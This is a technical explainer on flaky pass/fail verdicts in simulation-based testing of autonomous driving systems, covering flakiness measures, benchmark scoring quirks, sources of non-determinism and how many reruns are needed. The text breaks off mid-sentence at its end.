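# Non-deterministic pass and fail verdicts in simulated driving tests, and what they show about reliability

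## How a simulated driving test reaches a verdict

Simulation-based testing of autonomous driving runs the driving software in a virtual world and checks whether the car it controls gets through a set of traffic situations safely. Developers rely on it because staging dangerous situations with real cars is expensive and risky. They also rely on it because a computer should be able to replay the same situation as often as needed, although in practice the replays do not always produce the same result.

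Suppose an engineer tests a simulated car on an unprotected left turn, where it must cross a lane of oncoming traffic that no red light is holding back. On the first run, the car waits for a gap and crosses safely. The engineer runs the test again without changing anything, and the car turns into the path of an oncoming van. Such differences between runs are common. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran each test in a standard set of 220 ten times, and the number of safety violations differed between runs in 43.6 percent of the tests.

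The *driving system* is the software under test, which may be one learned policy or several modules. It reads sensor data and steers, accelerates and brakes the simulated car, called the *ego vehicle*. A *test* is one fully specified scenario. It defines the road, weather, other road users, starting positions and speeds, and the rule for judging the outcome. A *run* is one execution of a test, and its *verdict* is the pass or fail result of applying that rule. A test is *flaky* if its verdict changes between runs even though the test and the driving system stay the same.

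### The loop inside a run

For the left turn, the test specification fixes the junction, the route the ego vehicle should follow, and where the oncoming cars start and how fast they go. The simulator builds a world to match and then advances it in small steps, or ticks, typically of 0.05 simulated seconds. Each tick goes through the same cycle:

1. The simulator computes what the ego vehicle's virtual sensors would register at that moment, such as a camera image, laser range measurements and the current speed.
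2. The driving system turns this data into a driving command: a steering angle and a throttle or brake setting.
3. The simulator applies the command and moves the ego vehicle and everything else in the world forward by one tick.

A ten-second left turn takes 200 such cycles. The *trace* is the log of these cycles, an alternating sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on). The run ends when the ego vehicle reaches its destination or the time limit expires. Some test set-ups also abort a run early, for instance when the ego vehicle strays more than 30 metres from its route.

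Engineers call this loop *closed* because each command changes the world that the sensors register next. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with open-loop evaluation, which replays recorded expert driving and measures how closely the driving system's plans match it. The system never drives the path it plans, so its mistakes don't affect what the sensors register next. Open-loop evaluation takes little compute and repeats almost perfectly, but its traditional distance measures are a poor guide to actual driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems. UniAD, whose plans lay closest to the recorded paths, had the second-lowest closed-loop score. A newer family of open-loop scores, which check plans for collisions and progress, predicted closed-loop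 results much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

The closed loop also lets small differences grow. If the ego vehicle pulls away one tick later in the second run than in the first, an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers about 0.7 metres in that time. The next camera image is then slightly different, the next command may be too, and the difference carries forward through every remaining tick. In an open-loop evaluation, it would affect only one plan.

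Four simulators come up repeatedly in research on this problem. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on the Unreal game engine, is the most widely used for closed-loop testing. MetaDrive, also open source, is lighter and can assemble road maps automatically from blocks such as curves, roundabouts and junctions. BeamNG models vehicles as soft bodies that deform. Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator, is relevant here mostly as a comparison. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) used it in *Beyond Infraction Scores* to test a warehouse robot with the same method they applied to driving systems in CARLA.

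Some of what happens in a run is random by design. A simulator may choose the starting positions of background cars at random, or randomly drop some laser measurements to imitate an imperfect sensor. A *random seed* is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of random numbers. Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because software and hardware can introduce differences that no seed controls.

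### From a trace to pass or fail

The verdict rule has to reduce a whole trace to one of two values. It usually does this by computing some quantity from the trace and comparing it with a threshold. For the left turn, a natural quantity is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other vehicle over all ticks, d_min, and the rule might be:

fail if d_min ≤ θ

With θ = 0, only contact counts as a failure. With θ = 0.5 metres, coming within half a metre also counts. If two runs of the turn have smallest distances of 0.6 and 0.4 metres, both pass under the contact rule and the test looks stable, but the second run fails under the half-metre rule. A rule can also hide variation among failures. In an example from Osikowicz and colleagues, an ego vehicle takes slightly different paths in two runs but goes through a red light in both, so both runs count as the same failure. How flaky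 a test looks depends on the verdict rule as well as on the simulator and the driving system.

Near misses are common enough for the choice of threshold to matter. In one experiment, Bulat and colleagues gradually narrowed a corridor between street barriers and a vending machine. Three of the driving systems drove through without contact a total of 42 times. In 15 of those runs, the ego vehicle cleared a barrier by less than 13 centimetres, the allowance the experimenters had set for wing mirrors. All 42 runs pass if only contact counts as a failure, but more than a third would fail if the rule also required the mirror allowance.

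Evaluators also disagree about which events should count. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 269 turns in simulators that reconstruct real streets from driving logs. A car can run a red light and still pass, and turns that end in a collision caused by another vehicle are not counted. These rules are reasonable for a benchmark meant to isolate the ability to turn, but they mean that a pass there does not mean the same thing as a pass in CARLA.

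### Bench2Drive and its two scores

Much of the evidence on flaky driving tests comes from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 220 test routes built on the CARLA simulator. Each route is roughly 150 metres long and contains a single critical event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, a vehicle cutting in, or an unprotected left turn. Earlier CARLA routes ran for kilometres and contained around a hundred events, which made it hard to tell what had caused a low score. Bench2Drive is now the default closed-loop benchmark for driving systems that use one learned model to turn sensor data into a planned path.

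Bench2Drive's main measure is the *driving score*. For one route it is

driving score = R × p₁ × p₂ × …

where R is the percentage of the route that the ego vehicle completed and each p is a penalty factor for one infraction. The factors are those in the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the scoring rules of a public competition on the simulator: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. Evaluators average the score over all routes. The *success rate* is stricter, since a route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100.

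Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, describe a left turn that shows the difference. Their driving system, TransFuser++, set off when the light turned green, did not react to an oncoming vehicle and hit it, then returned to its lane and finished the route. With no other infraction, a clean run and a run like that one score as follows:

- Clean crossing: 100 × 1 = 100, a success.
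- Collision, then recovery: 100 × 0.60 = 60, not a success.

If a driving system produced one run of each kind, its average driving score would be 80 and its success rate 50 percent. A system that finished every route but ran one stop sign each time would also average 80, but its success rate would be zero. The average driving score therefore cannot distinguish inconsistent driving from driving that is consistently slightly wrong, so measuring flakiness requires the results of individual runs.

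Driving score and success rate still differ noticeably on current systems. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues reran eight driving systems on all 220 routes, TFv6, a successor of TransFuser++, averaged a driving score of 94.47 with a success rate of 85.91 percent, failing about one route in seven.

A driving system that crashes can get a higher driving score than one that stops safely, which matters when people treat the score as a measure of safety. In another of Bulat and colleagues' experiments, two parked cars blocked the road and the correct response was to stop. One system drove into the parked cars every time and averaged 52.2 at the widths where the road was blocked, while the systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. The system that crashed scored higher because it completed more of the route.

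Multiplying the penalties also meant that developers could sometimes get a higher score by having the ego vehicle stop before the end of the route. If an ego vehicle hits another vehicle in every tenth of a long route, its score peaks at 7.2 after two tenths (20 × 0.60²) and falls to 0.6 by the end. For this reason, version 2.1 of the CARLA Leaderboard adds the penalties together in the denominator of the formula, so the same vehicle's score keeps rising and reaches 12.5 at the finish. Bench2Drive results generally use the older formula, which multiplies the penalties.

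Details outside the formula can also change scores. Wang and colleagues report that one driving system scored 65.89 under a protocol that penalises slow driving within the driving score, and 73.86 under one that reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found a fault in Bench2Drive's test harness, the code that connects a driving system to the simulator. Its default controller sometimes replaced the driving system's steering with an angle toward the next point on the route. On a subset of ten routes, removing this override cut UniAD's score from 53.42 to 19.76 but barely changed the score of VAD, a similar system. A verdict therefore depends on the whole set-up, including the harness, so two laboratories that use the same benchmark may not have run the same test.

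### Failure probability, operational profile and reliability

When verdicts vary between runs, a test is better described by its *failure probability* p(x), the chance that a run with parameter values x ends in a fail, than by a single pass or fail. For the left turn, x could be the time gap between oncoming cars. A test with p(x) equal to 0 or 1 always gives the same verdict. At p(x) = 0.3, two independent runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and both pass with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so an engineer who reruns a test once and gets a second pass has learned rather little.

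A failure probability applies to one set of parameter values, but real driving involves many. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of situation occurs in the driving that a reliability claim covers. Suppose a driving system fails 0.1 percent of left turns with wide gaps and 5 percent of those with tight gaps. If 90 percent of turns have wide gaps, it fails 0.59 percent of turns overall. If only 50 percent do, the same system fails 2.55 percent.

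*Reliability* is the probability of driving without a specified failure over a stated distance, time or number of situations, under a stated operational profile. In the invented example, if failures are independent, the chance of completing 100 left turns without a failure is about 55 percent under the easier profile and about 8 percent under the harder one. A reliability figure is close to meaningless unless it states both the profile and the kind of failure.

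People often confuse three questions about a simulated verdict. The first is whether it repeats when the identical test is rerun. The second is whether it changes smoothly with the parameters, so that a pass at one gap length is evidence about a slightly longer gap. A verdict can be repeatable without changing smoothly. Gao and colleagues could replay a stored run and get exactly the same result, but they also started the same turn from eight slightly different positions, headings, speeds and distances. In one simulator, most of the driving systems passed from some starts and failed from others on between 23 and 41 percent of the turns. The third question is whether the verdict holds on real roads. A simulator could reproduce every run exactly and still give tyres too much grip or simulate other drivers who always brake in time.

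## When the same test passes and fails

In one run of a CARLA test, the ego vehicle comes up behind a bicycle and avoids it, but in another run of the same test it hits the bicycle. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), the first systematic study of flaky driving tests, presents this pair of runs. An ordinary software test usually returns only a pass or a fail, but a driving test also produces measurements, such as the gap to the bicycle. The authors therefore defined two kinds of flakiness, one for the measurement and one for the verdict.

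### Hard and soft flakiness

Suppose an evaluator runs test i a total of n times and records one quantity in each run, for instance the smallest distance to another vehicle. Call the recorded values f₁, …, fₙ. *Soft flakiness* is their spread:

SFᵢ = max(f₁, …, fₙ) − min(f₁, …, fₙ)

*Hard flakiness* is a yes-or-no property. With θ as the threshold that separates a pass from a fail:

HFᵢ is true if at least one run has f > θ and at least one has f ≤ θ

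Hard flakiness is flakiness in the usual sense. Two invented left-turn tests, both with a threshold of 0.5 metres, show how the measures come apart:

- Test A has smallest distances of 0.9, 1.4, 2.2 and 3.1 metres in four runs. Its soft flakiness is 2.2 metres, but all four runs pass, so it is not hard flaky.
- Test B has smallest distances of 0.48, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.52 metres. Its soft flakiness is only 0.04 metres, but two runs fail and two pass, so it is hard flaky.

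Every hard flaky test has some soft flakiness, because some of its values are above the threshold and others are at or below it. A test can also have soft flakiness without being hard flaky, as test A does. The amount of soft flakiness is a poor guide to whether a test is hard flaky, since the distances in test A vary 55 times as much as those in test B, yet only test B is hard flaky.

At θ = 1 metre, test A would be hard flaky too, because its first run would fail. An evaluator can predict this from the measurements, but not from the verdicts alone.

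Soft flakiness can be large in single tests but barely change the average. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports reruns in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from driving data. The score of a single run varied with a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100 on the same model of graphics processor, and 16 points across different models. The average over all the rerun tests moved by only 0.4 and 1.4 points, respectively. This variation would hardly affect a comparison of two driving systems by their averages, but it could hide whether a software change fixed one particular failure.

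Amini and colleagues preferred the range to the standard deviation because they wanted a measure on the same scale as the quantity itself, but the standard deviation is on that scale too. Adding runs can only widen the range or leave it unchanged, so a soft flakiness figure from ten runs is not comparable with one from three. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with more runs.

### How often the verdict changes

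Amini and colleagues measured both kinds of flakiness in five set-ups. Three used CARLA with different drivers: the simulator's own autopilot; Pylot, a modular driving system that combines several neural networks with a conventional controller; and TransFuser, an earlier version of TransFuser++. The other two used BeamNG with its built-in driver. They generated 1,000 random tests per set-up (100 for TransFuser, which is slow) and ran each test ten times, for a total of 41,000 runs and about 78 days of machine time. They held fixed whatever sources of randomness the simulators let them control.

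A run failed on lane keeping if the ego vehicle strayed more than 0.5 metres from the centre of its lane. It failed on distance if the ego vehicle came within 0.5 metres of another vehicle or a static object, and on arrival if the ego vehicle ended more than one metre from its destination. The table gives the percentage of tests that were hard flaky on each requirement.

| Set-up | Lane keeping | Distance to vehicles | Distance to static objects | Arrival |
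|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, TransFuser | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, town junction with traffic | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, empty single-lane road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

For the worst requirement in each set-up, the rates run from about 1 percent to 74 percent. The two BeamNG set-ups share a simulator and a driver, yet lane-keeping verdicts changed in 0.9 percent of tests on the empty road and in 67 percent at the junction. The set-ups compute lane departures somewhat differently, but most of that gap probably comes from the more complex traffic situation at the junction. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of empty-road test in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*. They found 1 to 5 percent of tests flaky,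 depending on what they counted as a failure, and dropped those tests from their data.

Amini and colleagues also conclude that modular driving systems produce fewer flaky tests than end-to-end systems, which use a single neural network, because the modular Pylot did better than the end-to-end TransFuser in the same simulator. For lane keeping, 1.2 percent of Pylot's tests were flaky, compared with 40 percent of TransFuser's. TransFuser was slightly less flaky on distance to other vehicles, and neither system had any flaky tests on the remaining two requirements. Pylot's advantage on one requirement, with 100 TransFuser tests, is weak evidence for a general rule about design.

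Throwing out physically impossible runs would remove very little of the flakiness. Two of the authors watched all ten runs of each of 40 CARLA tests with noticeable soft flakiness. In one test, the streets disappeared and left the car off the ground. In 11, a vehicle behaved erratically, for example by spinning on the spot. The other 28 showed ordinary driving that differed from run to run: the ego vehicle hit another car in some runs and missed it in others, or stopped at a red light and did not set off again when it turned green.

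The figures for soft flakiness are harder to use. Amini and colleagues count a test as noticeably soft flaky if its spread in a given quantity exceeds 5 percent of the largest spread any test in the same set-up showed for that quantity. In their detailed counts, 4 to 98 percent of tests qualify, depending on the set-up and the quantity. In their introduction, they give the range as 4 to 68 percent, which later work repeats, including *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026).

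Neither range is much of a guide to how large the variation is, because the measure is relative. With TransFuser, the final distance to the destination varied noticeably in 98 of 100 tests, yet the largest spread was only 0.08 and no verdict changed. At the BeamNG junction, 744 tests changed verdict on distance to other vehicles, but only 462 counted as noticeably soft flaky. At least 282 tests therefore changed verdict because of variation that the authors had treated as negligible, as in test B.

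### Which requirements vary most

The best evidence for Bench2Drive comes from Osikowicz and colleagues, who ran each test ten times with TransFuser++ and found that 96 tests (43.6 percent) were flaky. They counted a test as flaky if the number of infractions of any type differed between any two runs. Of the 96 flaky tests, 46 had three or more different results, and the most variable had eight.

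This criterion is broader than hard flakiness. In one of the motorway tests, another car cuts into the ego vehicle's lane. In one run that car pulls ahead first, and the cut-in causes a severe collision that forces the ego vehicle to stop. In another run it stays behind, and the collision is mild enough for the ego vehicle to recover and finish the route. The outcomes differ, but both runs fail under any rule that forbids collisions. The 43.6 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of tests whose pass or fail verdict changed in those ten runs, at least for verdict rules based on infraction counts. The actual share could be much lower.

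The authors also calculated, for each flaky test, the standard deviation of each infraction count over the ten runs, and then averaged the results over the 96 tests:

- Driving much slower than surrounding traffic: 0.47
- Collisions with other vehicles: 0.32
- Time-outs during the critical event: 0.06
- Collisions with static objects: 0.03
- Collisions with pedestrians: 0.01
- Running red lights or stop signs: 0.00

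A test with one collision across its ten runs has a standard deviation of 0.30, and a test with one collision in each of five runs has 0.50. The average for vehicle collisions is therefore about what it would be if every flaky test had one collision in ten runs. The highest value for any test was 1.45, which is possible only if some runs contain several collisions.

Slow driving varies most, but it is arguably less serious than a collision. Under the Bench2Drive protocols that report speed separately, a test's verdict would not change if only speed varied.

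Osikowicz and colleagues' averages do not quite support their conclusion that CARLA can test the other requirements reliably. Each route has only one critical event, so most of the 96 tests presumably have no pedestrian stepping into the road, and those tests add zeros to the pedestrian average however erratic the driving is. Pedestrian collisions varied a lot in at least one test. The highest value for any one test was 0.63, which is more than a test can reach by alternating between no collision and one.

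Collision counts can also vary when the driving barely changes. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) describes a test in an older version of CARLA where the ego vehicle drove through a street barrier in much the same way in every run, but the simulator reported anything from zero to five collisions. In another test, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop, and the outcome itself varied between a deadlock, a safe crossing, a collision with the red car, and multiple collisions that also involved a motorcyclist.

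That earlier study found 40 of 128 CARLA tests flaky, or 31.3 percent, again with ten runs each. The rise to 43.6 percent doesn't show that the newer version of CARLA is less repeatable, because the authors had also switched to different tests and added slow driving, the most variable requirement, to the list of infractions.

In MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 tests met the same criterion. In one of them, the ego vehicle stayed in the middle lane in some runs and drifted to the edge of the road in others, where it hit the pavement. The earlier study had found no flaky tests among 200 in MetaDrive. That is consistent with a rate of 0.3 percent, at which a sample of 200 tests would contain no flaky tests more than half the time.

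### Collisions that do not come back

A flakiness rate depends heavily on which tests are in the denominator. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It used eight test generators, which are programs that search automatically for dangerous traffic situations, to produce 6,158 tests, and ran each one ten times. The first run ended in a collision in 658 tests. In 471 of those, the collision happened again in all nine reruns, and in the other 187 it was missing from at least one.

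Those 187 tests are only 3 percent of the whole set, but they are 28 percent of the tests that had revealed a collision, which matters to a developer trying to fix a crash. Each round of reruns reproduced between 86 and 91 percent of the collisions, so a single rerun would have missed many of the flaky tests.

In one of the flaky tests, a stationary car blocks the ego vehicle's path and another car is waiting at a red light. The ego vehicle got around the stationary car in every run. In 16 of 20 runs, it then stopped well behind the waiting car and the test passed. In the other four, it planned to drive alongside the waiting car, then turned left from a lane meant for going straight, cut across that car's path and hit it. Both plans began at about the same place and time.

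The 3 percent is probably too low, because the count seems to leave out any test that passed at first and crashed later. The 187 tests equal the 658 that crashed on their first run minus the 471 that crashed every time. A test that crashes in a fifth of its runs, as this one apparently does, has a four-in-five chance of passing its first run.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The figures of 74 percent for BeamNG, 43.6 percent for CARLA and 3 percent for Apollo do not show that one simulator is better than another, because each measures something different. The 74 percent refers to pass and fail verdicts on a single requirement, the 43.6 percent to any change in any infraction count, and the 3 percent to collisions only.

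How researchers chose the tests also matters, because a test in which nothing dangerous can happen will rarely be hard flaky in any simulator. Amini and colleagues drew their tests at random, Osikowicz and colleagues used a benchmark in which every route contains a critical event, and Huai and colleagues used generators that look for crashes.

How much results vary between runs depends on the driving system, even when the simulator and test stay the same. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (2026) reports three runs each of two driving systems on the same hard-braking test in CARLA. PDM-Lite, which follows hand-written rules, had exactly the same speed profile every time. The speed profile of Think2Drive, which was trained by reinforcement learning, varied substantially. Three runs per system on one test are limited evidence, but they show that CARLA does not have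 a single flakiness rate. The MetaDrive result is also limited to one setup, in which a small neural network that comes with the simulator drove on roads without pedestrians or cyclists.

Studies also differ in how they combine requirements. Suppose the ego vehicle leaves its lane in all ten runs of a test and hits another car in some of them. If a study reports each requirement separately, as Amini and colleagues do, the test counts as hard flaky on collisions. If it gives each run one overall verdict, the test fails all ten times and counts as stable.

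### What ten runs can miss

All three of the main studies ran each test ten times. If a test has failure probability p and its runs are independent, the chance of seeing both verdicts in n runs is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

because the only ways to miss the flakiness are n fails in a row and n passes in a row. For ten runs this gives:

| Failure probability p | Chance that ten runs show both verdicts |
|---|---|
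| 0.50 | 99.8% |
| 0.20 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 10% |

A test that fails 5 percent of the time passes ten runs in a row with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. In a set of 100 such tests, about 60 would look stable. So when a study reports that a test is not flaky, it means that the verdict did not change in ten runs. Even a test with the one-in-five crash rate of the Apollo example has an 11 percent chance of passing all ten runs. An evaluator needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure in a test that fails 5 percent of the time.

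These rarely failing tests matter in driving because a 5 percent chance of a collision on a routine left turn would be alarming in a real car, and ten runs usually miss a problem like that. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 tests with at least ten runs each, and adding runs if the results vary. This is a sensible first check on a simulator, but it adds runs where flakiness is already visible.

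In Amini and colleagues' data, the number of flaky tests found seems to have been still rising at ten runs. Of the tests that ten runs showed to be noticeably soft flaky with CARLA's autopilot, two runs would have found 37 percent, five runs 75 percent and nine runs 95 percent. The tenth run found the remaining 5 percent, and an eleventh would presumably have found more. At the BeamNG junction, where variation was more common, two runs would have found 71 percent and nine runs 99 percent.

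Tests in other areas of software can be repeated more often. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026), a study of tests for database software, ran each test 30 times and still warned that it might be underestimating flakiness. By its calculation, 10,000 runs would expose nearly every test that fails as rarely as 0.04 percent of the time. A TransFuser test in Amini and colleagues' study took 12 minutes, so running it 10,000 times would take about 83 days.

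Extra runs also help only if the conditions that make a test flaky are present. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) describes reruns of 137 ordinary software tests that earlier research had identified as flaky. On new hardware, 75 of them never changed verdict, and 61 of those passed every time in up to 100 runs. A test that fails 3 percent of the time would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100 runs. Most of the 61 must therefore fail very rarely, or fail only on machines like those where their flakiness was first noticed. If driving tests behave similarly, a test that is flaky in one laboratory could pass every run in another.

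## Where run-to-run differences come from

A test that is flaky on one computer can be stable on another, because the cause of the differences between its runs may be present on only one of them. The cause also affects what a changed verdict means. If a simulated car crashes in one run because the physics calculation went wrong, the crash is poor evidence about the driving system. But if it crashes because a slightly different camera image led to a different decision, the driving system may have a weakness that matters on a real road.

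### Randomness by design and by accident

Non-determinism occurs when identical inputs and settings produce different behaviour. Osikowicz and colleagues call it *intentional* when engineers add randomness to make a simulation more realistic. Human drivers are not fully predictable, for example, so a simulator may pick each background driver's next action from a probability distribution fitted to real traffic. Non-determinism is *unintentional* when it comes from bugs or from the software and hardware the simulator runs on.

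Intentional randomness is easier to deal with than unintentional non-determinism, which no single setting controls. An evaluator can usually repeat intentional randomness by fixing the random seed, or allow for it by running the test many times and limiting the share of failures.

The system under test can also be random. Valle and colleagues study three machines, none of them a car, whose randomness comes from different places:

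- A lift dispatcher runs in a deterministic simulator, but it assigns lifts with a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random choices.
- A small rover runs in the Gazebo simulator. Most of its variation comes from the physics engine, image processing and the delivery of messages between its software components.
- A robot arm uses GR00T N1.7, a model that generates movements from random noise, guided by camera images and an instruction. The same scene can therefore produce different movements.

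Like the robot arm, a driving system that samples its plans at random would produce different runs even in a perfect simulator.

### Order, clocks and messages

Much unintentional non-determinism starts when a program does the same work in a different order from one run to the next. A simulator splits its work into threads, such as physics, rendering and traffic, which run at the same time on several processor cores. The operating system schedules the threads, and the timing depends on what else the computer is doing. A thread may read a car's position just before another thread updates it in one run and just after in the next, so it gets the old value the first time and the new value the second.

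The order of a calculation can also change its result, because computers round numbers. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Osikowicz and colleagues list this kind of rounding among the likely causes of non-determinism. In *On Determinism of Game Engines Used for Simulation-Based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2022) argue that rounding is not a cause by itself, because the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding error every time if it adds the numbers in the same order. That seems right, and it means rounding matters only when something else, such as parallel work on a graphics processor, changes the order.

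Variable time steps are another source. A video game has to keep pace with real time on fast and slow computers, so many game engines measure how long the last frame took and advance the physics by that amount. Suppose a car brakes from 15 metres per second at 6 m/s², and the engine uses the simplest method, which moves the car by its current speed times the time step and then lowers the speed. The car stops after 19.1 metres with steps of 0.05 seconds, and after 18.9 metres with steps of 0.02 seconds. The difference of about 20 centimetres depends only on how busy the computer was, and it could change a verdict.

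Driving simulators avoid this problem with a *synchronous mode*, which fixes the time step and advances the simulation only when the test program sends a command. This doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, since Amini and colleagues used synchronous mode throughout and still found many flaky tests. Osikowicz and colleagues point to a known fault in how CARLA 0.9.15 detects collisions, which may explain some of the variation in its collision counts.

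Modular driving systems have their own timing problem. In Apollo, separate modules locate the car, detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. Each module runs at its own rate and publishes its results on a shared message bus. When the planning module starts a new plan, it uses the latest message of each kind it has received. If position messages come every 10 milliseconds and one arrives late, the planner uses the previous one. At 50 km/h, the car moves 14 centimetres between messages.

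Huai and colleagues tested whether message timing explains Apollo's variation. They recorded what was sent on the message bus during a test, worked out which messages the planner had probably used, and fed those to the planner on its own. It reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, or 97 percent. Rerunning the whole test reproduced an average of only 1,116, less than half a percent. Some of the 3 percent that didn't match may come from wrong guesses about which messages the planner had used. Apollo's planner therefore appears to be deterministic, and its plans differ because its inputs arrive at different times.

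Measuring a system's timing can change it. When Huai and colleagues recorded the inputs inside the planner instead of on the bus, they added about 50 milliseconds to a response that normally takes 220.

### What Chance and colleagues measured in CARLA

The idea that CARLA's game engine makes driving tests unrepeatable comes largely from Chance and colleagues. They left out the driving system to study the simulator alone. Cars and pedestrians at a T-junction followed fixed lists of points 10 centimetres apart. The cars and pedestrians passed each other safely in some tests and collided in others.

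The researchers ran each of six tests 1,000 times in synchronous mode with a fixed time step. They ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processor and graphics card from 0 to about 95 percent. They recorded the position of each car and pedestrian every tenth of a second, then calculated its standard deviation across runs. They reported the largest value for any car or pedestrian at any moment, and set the acceptable limit at 1 centimetre.

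| Situation | Load up to about 75% | Higher load |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians only, with or without a collision | Under a trillionth of a metre | Under a trillionth of a metre |
| Tests with cars, no collision | Within 1 cm | Over 1 cm |
| Tests with cars, before a collision | Within 1 cm | Over 1 cm |
| Tests with cars, after a collision | Over 1 cm | Over 1 cm |

The largest standard deviation was 59 centimetres, so the same car's position must have differed by about a metre or more between at least two runs.

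A collision could also affect cars that were not involved. In one test, a car hit a pedestrian, and about five seconds later a second car's position also began to vary between runs.

Large deviations can be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats matched almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. Ten runs would have had only a 3 percent chance of including one of those three. The paper therefore reports the worst case from 1,000 runs of each test instead of the average.

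They suspected that thread scheduling caused the effect of load. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75 percent load, but not to the level of an otherwise idle machine. Tying the simulator to a single processor core helped by only 2 percent. In earlier tests of the Unreal Engine, its settings for more deterministic behaviour had made no significant difference.

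Their main recommendations are to end a test at the first collision and to keep the load at or below 75 percent. With both restrictions, the largest deviation in any test was 0.98 centimetres, barely inside the limit. They also advise evaluators to:

- fix the time step, random seeds and software versions
- close programs that the test does not need
- increase the number of repeats tenfold at a time until they are confident that the worst deviation will stay within the limit
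- check the driving system separately for non-determinism.

The 75 percent figure applies to one computer and an old version of CARLA, so other laboratories would need to find their own limit. The general warning is still useful because running several simulations at once on one machine, an obvious way to save time, raises the load.

If any contact counts as a failure, a test can end at the first collision without changing the verdict. Ending it there does not suit Bench2Drive's driving score, which also depends on how much of the route the ego vehicle completes after a collision.

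### How a tiny difference becomes another manoeuvre

A difference of a centimetre often doesn't matter, because feedback can shrink differences as well as enlarge them. A car that drifts slightly to the left steers back towards the middle of its lane, and after a few seconds two runs may be almost identical again. The cars in Chance and colleagues' experiment kept steering back towards fixed points, which probably helped to keep the differences between runs small before a collision.

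Small differences between runs can grow when the driving system has to choose between two actions. Suppose it turns left only if the nearest oncoming car is at least 56 metres away. In one run it estimates the distance at 56.1 metres and sets off from the line. In the next it estimates 55.9 metres and waits. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s², this 20-centimetre difference in the estimate leads to a 4-metre difference in position after two seconds. From then on the ego vehicle meets different cars at different times in each run, so the two runs are unlikely to converge again.

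Huai and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation. They compared the paths that Apollo planned in reruns with those from the original run, using a distance that combines the differences at all points along a path. The median distance was 0.23 metres when the rerun ended in the same collision and 17.15 metres when it did not. The collision tended to disappear when Apollo planned a clearly different path, as in the example where it sometimes pulled up beside a waiting car and sometimes stopped behind it.

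The same process can affect other road users. In the Bench2Drive motorway test, another car cuts in either ahead of the ego vehicle or from behind it. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that small early differences in that car's path led to the two outcomes. The driving system then faced two different situations under the same test specification.

### Where two runs first differ

To find out where variation begins, Osikowicz and colleagues compared traces from repeated runs of the same test and looked for the first entry that differed. A trace starts with an observation, so odd positions are observations and even positions are actions. If the first difference is in an observation, the simulator produced different sensor data after identical commands. If it is in an action, the driving system gave a different command in response to identical data. (The paper's general rule has odd and even the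 wrong way round, but its examples and results use them correctly.)

All 220 CARLA tests differed between runs at some point, 217 of them within the first three observations. In 211 tests, the first sensor readings differed, before the driving system had given any command. In one of the three tests that differed later, the first difference was in an action, at position 18, so the driving system, TransFuser++, may have been the source.

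In MetaDrive, only 71 of 1,500 tests differed between runs. The difference began in the first or second observation in 58 of them, and in an action in nine.

The paper attributes most of the variation to the way the simulator sets up a scene. This is plausible because a difference in the first observation arises before the driving system acts. But the scenes may still have been identical if the sensors added different noise to the same view.

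The comparison method can also miss differences between commands because it uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitude. Two commands with throttle settings of 0.5 and 0.7, and no braking or steering, count as identical. If a driving system varied only its throttle in this way, the difference would first appear in the next observation, and the method would attribute it to the simulator. This could have happened in at most eight of the CARLA tests, since 211 differed before the first command and the method already attributes one to the driving system. Amini and colleagues also found no variation in the neural networks of Pylot and TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, when running them separately from the simulator.

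Osikowicz and colleagues also report a similarity score for whole traces, which is easy to misread. They scale the similarity of each pair of entries to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply all the values up to a given moment:

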